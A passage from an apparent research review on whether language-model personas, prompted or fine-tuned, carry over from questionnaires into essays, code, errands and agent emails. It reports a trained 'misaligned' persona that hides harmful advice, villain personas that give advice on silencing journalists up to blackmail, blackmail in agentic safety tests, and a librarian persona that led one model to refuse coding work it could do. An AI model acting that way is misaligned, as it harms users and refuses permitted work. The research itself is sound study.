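The Feeling prompt changed the questionnaire answers more than training did, but training had a much larger effect on both tasks. With the indirect replies, the prompt made the model more definite, while training made it less definite. Someone who saw only the questionnaire answers would have concluded that the prompt and training produced much the same persona, more strongly with the prompt.

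In the last row, the prompt contradicted the training. The questionnaire answers were almost the same as with the Thinking prompt alone, 11 percent compared with 9 percent. But training still affected the tasks. The trained model judged 33 percent of replies unclear, compared with 3 percent for the unmodified model under the same prompt. A prompt can therefore mask a trained tendency in questionnaire answers without removing it from the model's decisions.

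These are some of the largest effects in the study. The two trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B judged 64 and 67 percent of replies unclear, compared with 64 percent for the unmodified model. Liu and colleagues report that trained tendencies kept their direction under an opposing prompt in 73.9 percent of 138 comparisons, but this overstates their persistence. In about a quarter of the comparisons they count as retained, training had caused no shift or none remained under the opposing prompt, for example when a model chose the same option every time regardless of its training. Excluding those comparisons lowers the figure to about 68 percent. A tendency also counts as retained if the opposing prompt pushes in the same direction as the training. Comparing trained and unmodified models under the same prompt, as in the last two rows of the table, avoids this problem.

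It is less certain that these effects come from a preference for feeling over thinking. The definition of Feeling does not imply that a model should interpret replies as unclear. Training on thousands of gentle answers may simply make a model less likely to give definite answers. Lower ability is an unlikely explanation, since 22 of the 24 changes in scores on reading, science and mathematics tests were below 1.2 percentage points. The output format is harder to rule out. In another interpretation task, the Feeling version of Llama 3.1 8B gave a single label, as instructed, for only 77 of 1,009 items, and began 96 percent of its answers with "uncertain".

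### Models or measurement

These studies don't support using a model's broad self-description to predict how it will act in a separate session, except for a moderate match between chatbots' agreeableness scores and users' impressions. Across the studies, persona prompts also change self-descriptions more predictably than decisions. Most of the tasks require a single label, number or choice, so the results are weaker evidence about longer work such as essays and code, where a persona could also show in the style.

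Researchers disagree about why models' questionnaire answers and behaviour differ. Han and colleagues think models learn to describe a personality without having stable dispositions behind the description. Kocielnik and colleagues put much of the blame on the Big Five. Their results support this, because answers to more specific questions matched behaviour far better than Big Five answers did within the same conversation. But when the specific questions and the behaviour were in separate conversations, nine of the 11 models had no reliable positive link between the two. A better questionnaire can't fix that if a model's behaviour changes with the preceding text.

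Both teams mainly looked for links within a model, across runs that differed in little more than randomness and the system prompt. The links may be stronger when different models are compared. Kocielnik and colleagues mention that models which describe themselves differently also tend to behave differently, and suggest using self-reports to choose between models. But 11 models are too few to estimate such a correlation precisely, since an observed value of .50 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −.14 to .85. Researchers could get more cases by using Liu and colleagues' method to train dozens of versions of one model to have different amounts of a trait. They could then test whether the questionnaire ranks the versions in the same order as their behaviour does.

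## Prompted personas in essays, code and errands

Some researchers have described a persona in a model's prompt, asked the model for something closer to ordinary work than a single label or number, and examined the output.

### Writing about the writer

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave 44 personas to five open models. Each persona was one sentence in the system prompt, such as "You are a character who is happy" (or "an economist", or "economically left and socially libertarian"). The models filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, answered open questions such as "What are your music preferences?", and continued some of those answers into a short conversation.

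The questionnaires had their own scoring rules. For everything else, GPT-4o judged whether the writer seemed happy or sad, extroverted or introverted, economically left or right, and so on. It also judged characteristics that weren't part of the persona. When GPT-4o's confidence was low, the researchers counted the label as neutral.

They measured consistency with entropy, which is low when the labels for a persona agree and high when they are scattered:

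$$H = -\frac{\sum_{x \in X} P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible labels, such as happy and sad, and $P(x)$ is the share of outputs with label $x$. The entropy is 0 if all ten of a persona's essays seem happy, and 1 if five seem happy and five sad. Nine happy essays and one sad one give 0.47, so occasional lapses raise the entropy a lot. Reusens and colleagues treated a neutral label as a random guess, so a persona that doesn't show in the outputs scores as badly as one that keeps changing.

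Some personas were easier to keep up than others. When the persona specified the characteristic in question, Llama 3.3 70B's average entropy was 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. Consistency also depended heavily on the type of task. The table gives each task's average consistency rank, from 1 (least consistent) to 5 (most consistent).

| Task | Characteristics in the persona | Other characteristics |
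|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 4.10 | 4.25 |
| Questionnaire | 3.50 | 3.85 |
| Essay | 3.45 | 3.15 |
| Conversation (two replies) | 2.40 | 2.55 |
| Single reply | 1.55 | 1.20 |

Social media posts ranked above questionnaires for consistency, which doesn't fit Reusens and colleagues' conclusion that models are more consistent in structured tasks, since a post is less structured than a questionnaire. How much opportunity each task gives a model to show its persona may explain the ranking better. The researchers derived the chat questions from the prompts for posts, so the subjects were similar. But people use posts to present themselves, and they can answer a question about music without revealing their job or views on tax. When the researchers read the replies, they found that political views and occupations rarely came up in conversation. Consistency rose slightly with a second reply,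 which gave the persona another chance to appear.

A persona's consistency in one kind of task was usually a poor predictor of its consistency in another, so a persona that was consistent in the questionnaires could easily be inconsistent in the essays.

In chat, the characteristics named in the prompt were not significantly more consistent than those it left out. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution about using prompted personas in conversation. But it doesn't show that the personas had no effect, because entropy measures how consistent a characteristic is, not whether the prompt changed it. Unless told otherwise, the models tended to come across as happy, agreeable and conscientious. If a model sounds sad every time it has a sad persona and happy every time it has any other, the entropy is 0 in both cases, even though the sad persona reversed the model's apparent mood.

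The direction of the labels is more informative. Qwen2.5 32B generally followed the descriptions, sounding happy or sad as instructed and making its occupation clear. It had more trouble being antagonistic or careless, perhaps because developers train models not to be.

A persona has even more room to show in a life story than in a social media post. Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, started with the personality scores of 290 real people on six broad traits and nine narrower scales, such as social anxiety. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's scores into a profile of about 1,000 words, including examples of how such a person behaves. GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-part interview about their life, producing a story of about 8,000 words.

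To test whether the stories expressed the right personality, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash remove the biographical details from the profiles. Models then read a story and tried to pick its profile out of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each chose correctly 79 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Gemini 3 Flash reached 95 percent, but having edited the profiles may have helped it.

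In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the story and completed the personality questionnaire for its narrator. Its trait scores correlated with the real person's at .75 on average. When people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, their two sets of scores typically correlate at .89.

The persona carries over strongly from the description to the finished text, but nearly everything about the task makes that easier. The profile is long and specific, and the interview asks about the narrator's life, so the text is about the persona. The model has no facts to get right and no user with a competing goal. Eight thousand words give a reader many chances to notice a trait. The four wrong profiles came from randomly chosen people, so a matcher often had to tell apart personalities that were not very similar.

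Some matches may not have required judging personality. Wigler and colleagues searched the stories for sentences that nearly repeated a questionnaire item and found none, but the matchers compared the stories with profiles, not questionnaires. If a profile gave rewriting emails four times as an example of conscientiousness, and a story included the same habit, a matcher could pair them from that detail alone.

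The stories were only weakly related to how the same people talked. For 248 participants, the researchers compared ten features of the stories, such as warmth and vulnerability, with the same features in each person's recorded conversations. Nine correlated significantly, but only at .13 to .27. Even these correlations may be too high, because the profiles included biographical facts taken from transcripts of the participants' conversations.

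Wigler and colleagues suggest that Han and colleagues found little effect of personas on behaviour because they described each persona in only one sentence. A detailed profile probably does help, but Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 detailed characters and still couldn't get questionnaire answers to match behaviour in a separate session. The tasks may therefore matter more than the descriptions, since playing a card game doesn't require the player to reveal who they are.

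### Errands that never mention the trait

Companies increasingly use models to stand in for customers, for example when testing a website. Such a model is of little use if it plays a vegan who talks convincingly about animal welfare and then orders a burger. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether personas control such decisions, using 2,460 tasks and 20 models, including several of the strongest from 2026.

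In each task, the system prompt describes an invented person with hundreds of attributes, one of which might be a vegan diet. The model then gets an errand in which diet should determine what it does, but the errand never mentions veganism. The researchers staged this errand in four ways:

- In a questionnaire, the model answers three questions about which dish it would like, each with two plant-based and two meat options.
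- In a chat, an assistant recommends dinners and keeps tempting the model with animal products.
- On a mock restaurant website, the model places an order.
- In a desktop program, it does the same by looking at the screen and clicking.

The model counted as having the trait only if every dish it chose was vegan. Someone choosing dishes at random would pass the questionnaire one time in eight.

Other tasks test several traits together. In one, the persona is a programmer who writes no comments, indents by two spaces and avoids error-handling code. The model has to write a function that reads a temperature log, and it passes only if its code shows all three habits.

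The best model overall, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 86.7 percent of the tasks with one trait and 82.8 percent of those with several. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6 and 80.6 percent. Weaker models' pass rates fell much more on tasks with several traits. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 72.1 to 40.8 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 64.8 to 36.4.

Huang and colleagues suggest that holding several traits in context strains a model's attention, though they acknowledge that passing several checks is harder than passing one even without that strain. If a model kept each trait 72 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would keep all three 37 percent of the time, which is close to Luna's result. The same calculation gives an expected 58 percent for Astra, which did far better. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it gives no sign that combining traits made each one harder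 to keep.

The benchmark presents the same scenarios as questionnaires and as errands, so it can also test whether a forced choice predicts what a model does. Huang and colleagues compared 140 single-trait scenarios on six OpenAI models. Luna passed 120 of them in the questionnaire, then failed 37 of those in the desktop program. The researchers' counts imply that of the 20 scenarios Luna failed in the questionnaire, it passed 7 in the program. Luna was therefore about twice as likely to show the trait in the program after passing a scenario in the questionnaire (69 percent) as after failing it (35 percent). For Astra, the figures were 86 and 48 percent.

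So the questionnaire helped predict what the model did on the errand, although an auditor couldn't rely on it for any single decision. It had an advantage over a Big Five questionnaire because its questions were about the same decision the errand required. Some of the agreement may also come from scenarios that are easy both as questions and as errands.

Some failures in the desktop program are unrelated to the persona, such as misreading the screen or clicking the wrong button, but others clearly involve it. In one task, the models had to choose apps for a new phone while playing a persona who distrusted social media. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed the setup without difficulty but chose apps for photo sharing and public feeds.

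A pass can be misleading too, because the model might have made the same choice without the persona. Huang and colleagues designed the errands so that someone with a contrasting trait would choose differently, but a model told nothing about diet might still order the chickpea curry. To measure how many of the choices the persona caused, researchers would need to repeat the errands with the trait removed from the profile.

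### Personas and the quality of the work

Researchers can check whether a persona also affects a model's effort by asking the model for code, because they can run the code and count the tests it passes.

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks each. The system prompt contained either no persona or a biography, several paragraphs long, of a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer or a research librarian. None of the biographies gave instructions about how to write the code. Each model did every task five times with each of the four system prompts, for a total of 480 answers. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

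| Model | Persona | Change in length | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | – | 92.2% |
| | Thorough engineer | +16% | 86.9% |
| | Minimalist engineer | −30% | 89.7% |
| | Librarian | −20% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | 96.8% |
| | Thorough engineer | −3% | 95.7% |
| | Minimalist engineer | −25% | 96.0% |
| | Librarian | −9% | 94.5% |

None of the personas improved correctness. Both models were already close to the maximum without one, so the experiment couldn't have detected much improvement.

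Salomon and colleagues included the librarian only to check whether a long prompt has an effect regardless of its content. Her biography doesn't mention programming, yet in 55 of 60 answers Opus 4.8 gave an in-character disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer". Twelve answers contained no code. GPT-5.5 gave no such disclaimers and never refused to write code.

The twelve answers without code scored zero, which accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in Opus 4.8's correctness. The other 48 passed about 84 percent of the tests on average, so the persona may also have made the code somewhat worse. The model passed 92 percent of the tests without a persona, so its refusals came from unwillingness rather than inability.

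The researchers counted the disclaimers and refusals only after noticing them, so this result was not part of the registered plan. The difference between the models in correctness was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the possibility that personas affect some tasks more than others, but the difference in length still was.

The minimalist engineer persona had a clearer effect on style. It shortened Opus 4.8's answers and made the structure of its code more similar across runs. But the biography states that the engineer's code is usually shorter than his teammates', which is close to an instruction. GPT-5.5 barely reacted to the other two biographies but also wrote less under this one, so it did respond to an explicit cue.

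Users more often assign a role that suits the task. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests in which users had told a chatbot to act as, for example, a cardiologist or a data scientist. They made a copy of each request without the role. They then added the same rules to both versions, such as "exactly 8 sentences" or a ban on commas, which a program could check. Eight models answered both versions and then continued the conversation with a simulated user.

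The roles made most models more thorough. An LLM judge used the same checklist to score the expert depth of answers with and without the role from 1 to 5. The role raised this score by 0.4 to 1.0 points in six models and left it almost unchanged in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The gain remained after the researchers adjusted for length, and judges from other companies also found it. In one example, a user wanted code to detect sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. When the request included "as a data scientist", the answer covered how to handle a shortage of positive cases and warned that giving fluids could harm patients with brain injuries.

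A prompted role indicates what sort of answer the user wants, and that information may explain the role's effect better than the character does. A request for "the detail a specialist would expect" might have the same effect without any persona.

Every model broke the rules more often when it had a role. The share of answers that satisfied all the rules fell from 75 to 58 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the smallest decline, and from 89 to 59 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest. Differences in length don't explain this, and a judge's taste doesn't either, because a program checked the answers. Compliance fell more for rules about what the text contained than for rules about its outer structure. A company that assigns its model a role could therefore get reports that are more expert but no longer fit its template.

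Ji and colleagues also scored how well each answer suited its role. Seven of the eight models scored 87 to 93 out of 100 for appropriate tone and vocabulary, but only 68 to 80 for showing the role's experience, outlook and values. The eighth, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 76 and 47. The models seem to reproduce the style of a profession more easily than the perspective of someone in it.

This comparison is only suggestive, because human annotators agreed poorly about tone. The researchers also scored style only in the version with a role, so the high scores for tone don't show that the role changed the tone. A clinical guideline on heart failure will probably sound clinical even if the user never mentions a cardiologist.

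### Requested and unrequested personas

The table shows what changed in each study when the prompt contained a persona. "Not measured" means the study had no separate measure of that outcome.

| Study | Content | Style | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusens and colleagues | Occupation and politics appeared, but rarely in chat | Mood and extraversion changed | Not measured |
| Wigler and colleagues | Strong change in the events and feelings narrated | Not measured | Not measured |
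| Huang and colleagues | Most choices fitted the trait | Coding habits often fitted it | Not measured |
| Salomon and colleagues | Opus 4.8 added disclaimers | Length and structure changed, mainly in Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 sometimes refused; no persona improved correctness |
| Ji and colleagues | More specialist detail in most models | Tone suited the role, but without a comparison | More thorough in most models, less careful about rules in all |

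Most of these results don't require a model to have a character of its own. Developers train models to follow system prompts, and a model that did this well would order vegan food for a vegan persona even if it had no preferences. The order shows that the model can apply a description to a decision.

The prompt can also explain why a persona appears in two tasks. When GPT-6 Astra chooses vegan dishes in a questionnaire and again on a restaurant website, it has read the same profile both times. If a model with no profile favoured vegan food in both places, the common cause would most likely be its training. A persona that nobody requested is therefore better evidence of a stable disposition. It also matters more to auditors, who can read a system prompt but can't directly read what a model learned in training.

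Behaviour that goes beyond the persona's description is somewhat stronger evidence than behaviour that merely follows it. Opus 4.8 refused to write code as the librarian, although the biography contained no instruction to refuse. Reusens and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 32B made its economists introverted and its other professionals extroverted, although the prompts specified only their jobs. The models must have filled in these details from learned associations. But the prompts still determined the characters, so the refusals don't show that Opus 4.8 is reluctant to program when it has no persona.

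Prompted personas are more useful as positive controls. The librarian's effect on Opus 4.8 shows that a persona can appear even in programming tasks, and that counting refusals and failed tests can detect it. But political personas seldom showed in answers about music, even when the prompt specified them. A researcher who looks for unprompted political leanings in such answers will probably miss any that exist.

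## Trained personas in chat replies and in agents' emails

Developers can also fine-tune a model to show a persona by default, with no prompt describing it. This is called character training, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use it without publishing the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025) and applied it to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. If one of these models is sarcastic in both a chat and an email, the sarcasm can't come from the prompt.

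### How the training works

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, remorseful, sycophantic and loving personas, and a misaligned one that hides harmful advice behind a friendly manner. They wrote each persona a constitution of roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous persona.

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered a set of chat prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. The next step, direct preference optimisation, trains the small model to favour the larger model's replies over its own. For a prompt $x$, an in-character reply $y_c$ and an ordinary reply $y_r$, the training reduces the loss

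$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a reply's probability under the original model, $\pi$ is its probability under the model in training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, scales the difference. The loss falls as the in-character reply becomes more probable relative to the ordinary one.

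The training examples leave out the constitution, so the small model learns to answer plain questions in character. Some of the prompts are already work tasks, such as the requests for a summary of *The Great Gatsby* and a school curriculum on financial literacy used to train the poetic persona. But $x$ is always a user's message in a chat, and the formula doesn't reward the model for staying in character anywhere else.

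In the last stage, the model writes its own training data. It answers each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request to write its biography, 1,000 times, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Training on this material is meant to add details that the constitution lacks.

In one example, the second stage of training changed the model's subject as well as its style. Llama's haiku are usually about winter, twilight or moonlight. The humorous persona still wrote about snowflakes after the first stage, but after the second it wrote a haiku that began "My thoughts are popcorn".

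Training a persona can also affect accuracy. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 67.4 percent to 53.9 percent after it was trained on the misaligned persona. The drop may reflect learned mistakes rather than sabotage, because many of the training examples contained subtly wrong answers. The same persona barely changed Qwen's score.

Maiya and colleagues report that the two benevolent personas they tested caused no notable loss of ability. That is mostly right, although both personas lowered Qwen's score by about seven points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers didn't test programming, creative writing or tool use.

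### A choice visible only in the writing

Maiya and colleagues measured how training changed the models' preferences by combining a forced choice with an ordinary reply. The system prompt names two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt the one it prefers without revealing its choice. The model then answers a message that a real user sent to a chatbot, and GLM 4.5 Air judges from the answer which trait the model picked.

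The researchers drew the pairs at random from a list of 144 traits and turned 25,000 of these judgments into Elo ratings. Each trait appeared in about 350 comparisons. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

Some convergence was to be expected, since all three models had learned from the same teacher's replies. Part of the rise in correlation may also come from clearer preferences. The ratings were much closer together before training, so chance could reorder them more easily, and the measured correlation would probably have been lower even if the models' underlying preferences had agreed equally well. GLM 4.5 Air was also both teacher and judge, and it may detect a trait more readily when another model expresses it as GLM 4.5 Air would. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying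 on models as judges may make their results circular, and recommend adding human raters and other judges.

This method comes closer to ordinary work than asking a model for "A" or "B", because the preference has to appear in an answer to someone's question. But it can't show whether a model's choice predicts its writing, because the writing is the only record of the choice. If a model picked "blunt" but could write only warmly, the judge would record a preference for warmth.

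One version of the prompt told the model to pick a trait at random. If one trait keeps winning under that instruction, the model may be picking it often, or it may show that trait regardless of which one it picks. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model to name its choice after answering and checking how often the judge's guess matches. But the model might name whatever trait its answer happened to show, so it would be better to record the choice in advance, somewhere the model can't see it while writing.

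### From chat replies to emails

To test how firmly the personas held, Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier for each of the three models to predict which of the 11 personas had produced a reply. They then tried to make the models drop their personas with instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." The classifiers generally recognised trained personas more reliably than those set by a system prompt, which the models often dropped to reply as the usual helpful assistant.

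In a harder test, the original model answered a question in its normal manner and the trained model had to continue when the user wrote "Tell me more". The researchers scored this with macro-F1. For each persona, the F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of texts labelled with that persona that really came from it, and recall $R$, the share of the persona's texts that got the right label:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

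If the classifier finds 40 percent of the poetic replies and is right 80 percent of the time when it answers "poetic", the F1 is 0.53. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all personas. The fully trained models scored 0.95 (Llama), 0.86 (Qwen) and 0.95 (Gemma). With only the first stage of training, they scored between 0.66 and 0.84, so the models' writing about themselves made the personas harder to dislodge.

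Qwen's lower score fits a remark in Interconnects, co-author Nathan Lambert's newsletter, that Qwen models have more rigid personalities that are harder to edit out. Each model had its own classifier, so the lower score could also mean that Qwen's classifier was worse.

An independent replication in 2026 used the released models and classifiers to test whether the personas also appear when a model works as an agent. It covered ten personas, leaving out the misaligned one. In the chat condition, each model answered 300 ordinary prompts with no system prompt. In the agent condition, the model received a long system prompt listing the tools it could use, followed by a task from a user. It wrote tool calls in a structured format and read simulated results until it called the tool for sending an email. The classifier then classified only the body of that email.

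The classifiers recognised the personas in chat replies with a macro-F1 of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. In the emails, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.55, while guessing would give about 0.09. The chat scores are probably close to the classifiers' best, because the classifiers had learned from replies to the same collection of prompts.

The emails still contained traces of the personas. Emails from the original models scored near chance, those from models with the first stage of training scored 0.18 to 0.26, and those from fully trained models scored highest. A classifier that couldn't detect personas in emails wouldn't have produced this rise. Training therefore affected text that the models wrote during a task, for a reader other than the user, with no persona in the prompt. This is some of the clearest evidence for carry-over, although the experiment is better known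 for the drop in scores.

### What the drop could mean

The drop could have three explanations other than a weaker persona. A classifier trained on chat replies may make more mistakes on other text. Emails are also short and conventional, which leaves little room for a persona to show. Finally, it may be appropriate for a model to set aside its usual manner when it writes on someone's behalf, since a user with a sarcastic assistant probably doesn't want it to send sarcastic emails to their landlord.

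The constitutions give some support to the last explanation, because many of their statements describe how the assistant treats the person it is talking to. The sycophantic persona agrees with the human's opinions, and the remorseful one keeps asking the human whether its help was good enough. An email to a supplier offers little occasion for either behavior. The poetic and mathematical personas should show a smaller drop, since they can appear in a description of almost anything. The drop varied between personas, so an easy test of this explanation would be to compare the drop for traits directed at the user with the drop for the others.

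Asking the same model for the same email in an ordinary chat can separate the effect of writing an email from the effect of working with tools. If the personas were as hard to recognise there as in the agents' emails, the cause would be the emails themselves or the classifier's trouble with them, not the tools. If they were as easy to recognise as in chat replies, the cause would be the agent setting.

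The original comparison lacked this control, but a follow-up added it. The models received the system prompt without the parts about tools and were told to draft the email instead of sending it. Their scores fell between those for chat replies and those for agents' emails. Most of the gap between chat replies and agents' emails came from the agent setting, and some came from writing an email.

This counts against all three explanations as the main cause, because drafted emails are also unfamiliar to the classifier, follow the same conventions and go out in the user's name. But it doesn't rule them out. An agent may write shorter emails than a chatbot does, which would give the classifier less text to classify. It may also write more formally when nobody will check the email before it goes out.

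In the agent setting, unlike in a chat, the model has to read a long list of tools, keep track of several steps and put the email inside a structured command. The follow-up removed all of these differences together. Adding them back one at a time would show which of them suppresses the persona. If it is the structured command, a developer could have the model write the email as plain text first and let a program send it. If it is the number of steps, the persona may fade during any long task. Small models may also be worse than large ones at handling a complicated format and a persona together, and all three models tested have at most 8 billion parameters.

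Scoring what the agent writes to its user would also help. Agents often report back after sending an email, and tact gives them no reason to drop the persona in that report. A remorseful model that writes a plain email but then apologises to its user for the wording has kept its persona, whereas an equally plain report would show that the persona has faded.

These scores also provide almost no information about effort and little about decisions. A classifier may fail to distinguish a loving agent from a nonchalant one because both wrote polite emails about a missed payment, even though only one offered the customer more time.

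### Training in chat and acting with tools

In much more capable models, training on chats can affect what the model does with tools. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas, then tested it in scenarios where it faced such a dilemma itself and acted through tools. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, although none of the training chats involved tools.

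This doesn't contradict the result with emails, because deciding whether to harm someone is part of the task in these scenarios, whereas sarcasm is never part of sending an email. The training data may matter as well. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on demonstrations of good behaviour is often insufficient, and teaching Claude to explain its reasons worked better. Training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail in the test but didn't improve Claude's results in a separate assessment. Character training uses both demonstrations, which are the in-character replies, and the model's writing about itself. Training on the model's writing about itself improved recognition in the emails, which fits this pattern.

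Another experiment by Anthropic shows that the same trained preference can generalise in different ways. Anthropic first trained models on documents describing different sets of values, then fine-tuned them all on the same preferences about cheese. Each model then showed new preferences that matched its own documents, including political opinions and preferences in art and transport. What a model learns from choosing between cheeses therefore depends on what it has already learned about the reasons for choosing them. Training on documents about values, followed by fine-tuning on short chats, could also improve behaviour in complex tasks with tools.

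The cheese result is discouraging for anyone trying to predict behaviour from forced choices. Two models could answer every question about cheese identically and still behave differently elsewhere, because the answers don't show which values each model has attached to them.

### Adopting an identity and acting on it

Berczi, Kim and colleagues created Personascope in 2026 to compare how far a model takes on a persona's identity with how far its behaviour changes. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. They used system prompts and biographical examples with all three models, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to be Voldemort or Stalin.

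GPT-4.1 scores the model's responses on 30 tests, giving two main measures from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth measures whether the model says it is the character and keeps saying so when asked to step out of the role. Value drift measures how far its answers move towards harm, for instance by helping with requests it would normally refuse.

The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort. In the second row, the fine-tuned persona appears only when the prompt contains a particular pair of tags.

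| Source of the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt with instructions to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All the versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, so an auditor who asked only "Who are you?" would have treated them as the same. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused to answer, while the others gave advice ranging from restrictive media laws to blackmail.

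The last two rows compare naming a character with and without an instruction to play it. Telling GPT-4.1 that it was Voldemort was enough to make it claim the identity, but value drift was more than three times as high when the prompt also included an instruction to answer every question in character. Much of the change in behaviour therefore came from following that instruction.

Across all the results, no model showed high value drift without also adopting the identity. Berczi and colleagues read this as a sign that behaviour doesn't change unless the model takes on the persona. The pattern may be partly a result of the scoring, because value drift includes a test that a model can pass only by answering in the persona's voice. The measure also misses harmless changes. The Marie Curie persona reached deep adoption with almost no value drift, but five of the six components of value drift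 measure misalignment or broken safety rules, so a model that steered every conversation towards chemistry as Curie would still score near zero.

Small changes in wording could matter as much as the source of the persona. In one test of the version with tags, the score fell from 0.80 to zero when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one. They use the open versions for their main results.

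The system prompt's high score seems to conflict with Maiya and colleagues' finding that trained personas resist pressure better than prompted ones. Both teams told models to drop the act, so pressure alone doesn't explain the difference. But GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B and probably follows a system prompt more faithfully. The teams also used different fine-tuning and different measures of success. One tested whether the model claimed to be a famous character, and the other tested whether it wrote in a recognisable manner. Nobody has yet run both kinds of training and both sets of tests on one model to settle the matter.

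Personascope tests almost everything through questions in a chat. One test does have the model write a Python function that reverses a piece of text, but the judge scores only the model's answer to a follow-up question about how a character from the 1990s can know modern Python. Checking whether the Voldemort persona's function works, and how its code is commented, would also test whether the persona carries over into ordinary work, with little extra effort.

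### Side effects of the training itself

*Persona Cartography* (2026) adapts character training to produce small sets of extra weights, each of which raises or lowers one Big Five trait. Each set changed its target trait more than the other traits, both in multiple-choice questionnaires and in text that an LLM judge scored. Questionnaire answers and writing changed together less reliably in studies of prompted personas.

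The trained traits also affected how models handled tasks and harmful requests, though all of these tests were conversations. When Gemma 3 27B worked on impossible problems over eight turns, the version with lower neuroticism expressed less frustration. Lowering agreeableness made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests more often, even though the researchers' definition of agreeableness included compliance. The definition also included concern for others.

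They also trained a control version, using a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. The control should have behaved like the original Llama, but when users wrongly told it that it had made a mistake, its rate of unnecessary apologies changed almost as much as that of the version trained to be more agreeable. Most of the change in the more agreeable version may therefore come from the training procedure rather than from agreeableness.

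Comparing a trained persona with the untrained model can't reveal this problem. The email experiment mostly avoids it, because a change shared by all the personas doesn't help a classifier tell them apart. But a study that found more errors in a loving model's code than in the original's would need a version trained on a neutral constitution before it could attribute the extra errors to the persona.

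## Evidence from inside the model

A model's choices and its writing can agree without having the same cause. Training could teach a model to rank harmful tasks low and separately teach it to put warnings in its emails, and the two habits would match even though neither influenced the other. Choices and writing can also share a cause and still disagree, if something else keeps that cause from affecting the writing. Researchers need a theory of what produces the outputs, or a way to examine the model's internal activity, to tell these cases apart.

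### One character or many habits

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, proposes a theory in which a language model's choices and writing share a cause. In this theory, the model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, because predicting the next words of a speech or a novel requires some grasp of who is speaking. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users meet in a chatbot. Each training example is evidence about this character, so training the model to give a certain answer makes it more likely to play the sort of character who would give that answer, in other situations as well.

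The theory predicts that preferences shown in forced choices will carry over to ordinary work, because the same Assistant that picks poetry over accounting also writes the quarterly report. But it doesn't predict that every preference will show in every document. A conscientious professional who loves poetry would still write a careful report for an accountancy firm, and developers train the Assistant to be conscientious. The theory can therefore explain the result of Zhou and Ackerman's essay contest, in which preferred prizes didn't improve the writing. A model that chose honesty in every dilemma and then routinely lied in its emails would be harder to explain.

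Marks and colleagues mention a rival view, which they don't share, that models "narrowly pattern-match" their inputs to their training data. If so, a model answers a question with options A and B as it was trained to answer such questions, and writes a report as it was trained to write reports. Behaviour should then carry over between similar tasks, and do so less as the tasks become less alike. The donation studies fit this prediction fairly well, since the models' rankings matched their advice about donations almost perfectly and had little or no effect on their accuracy.

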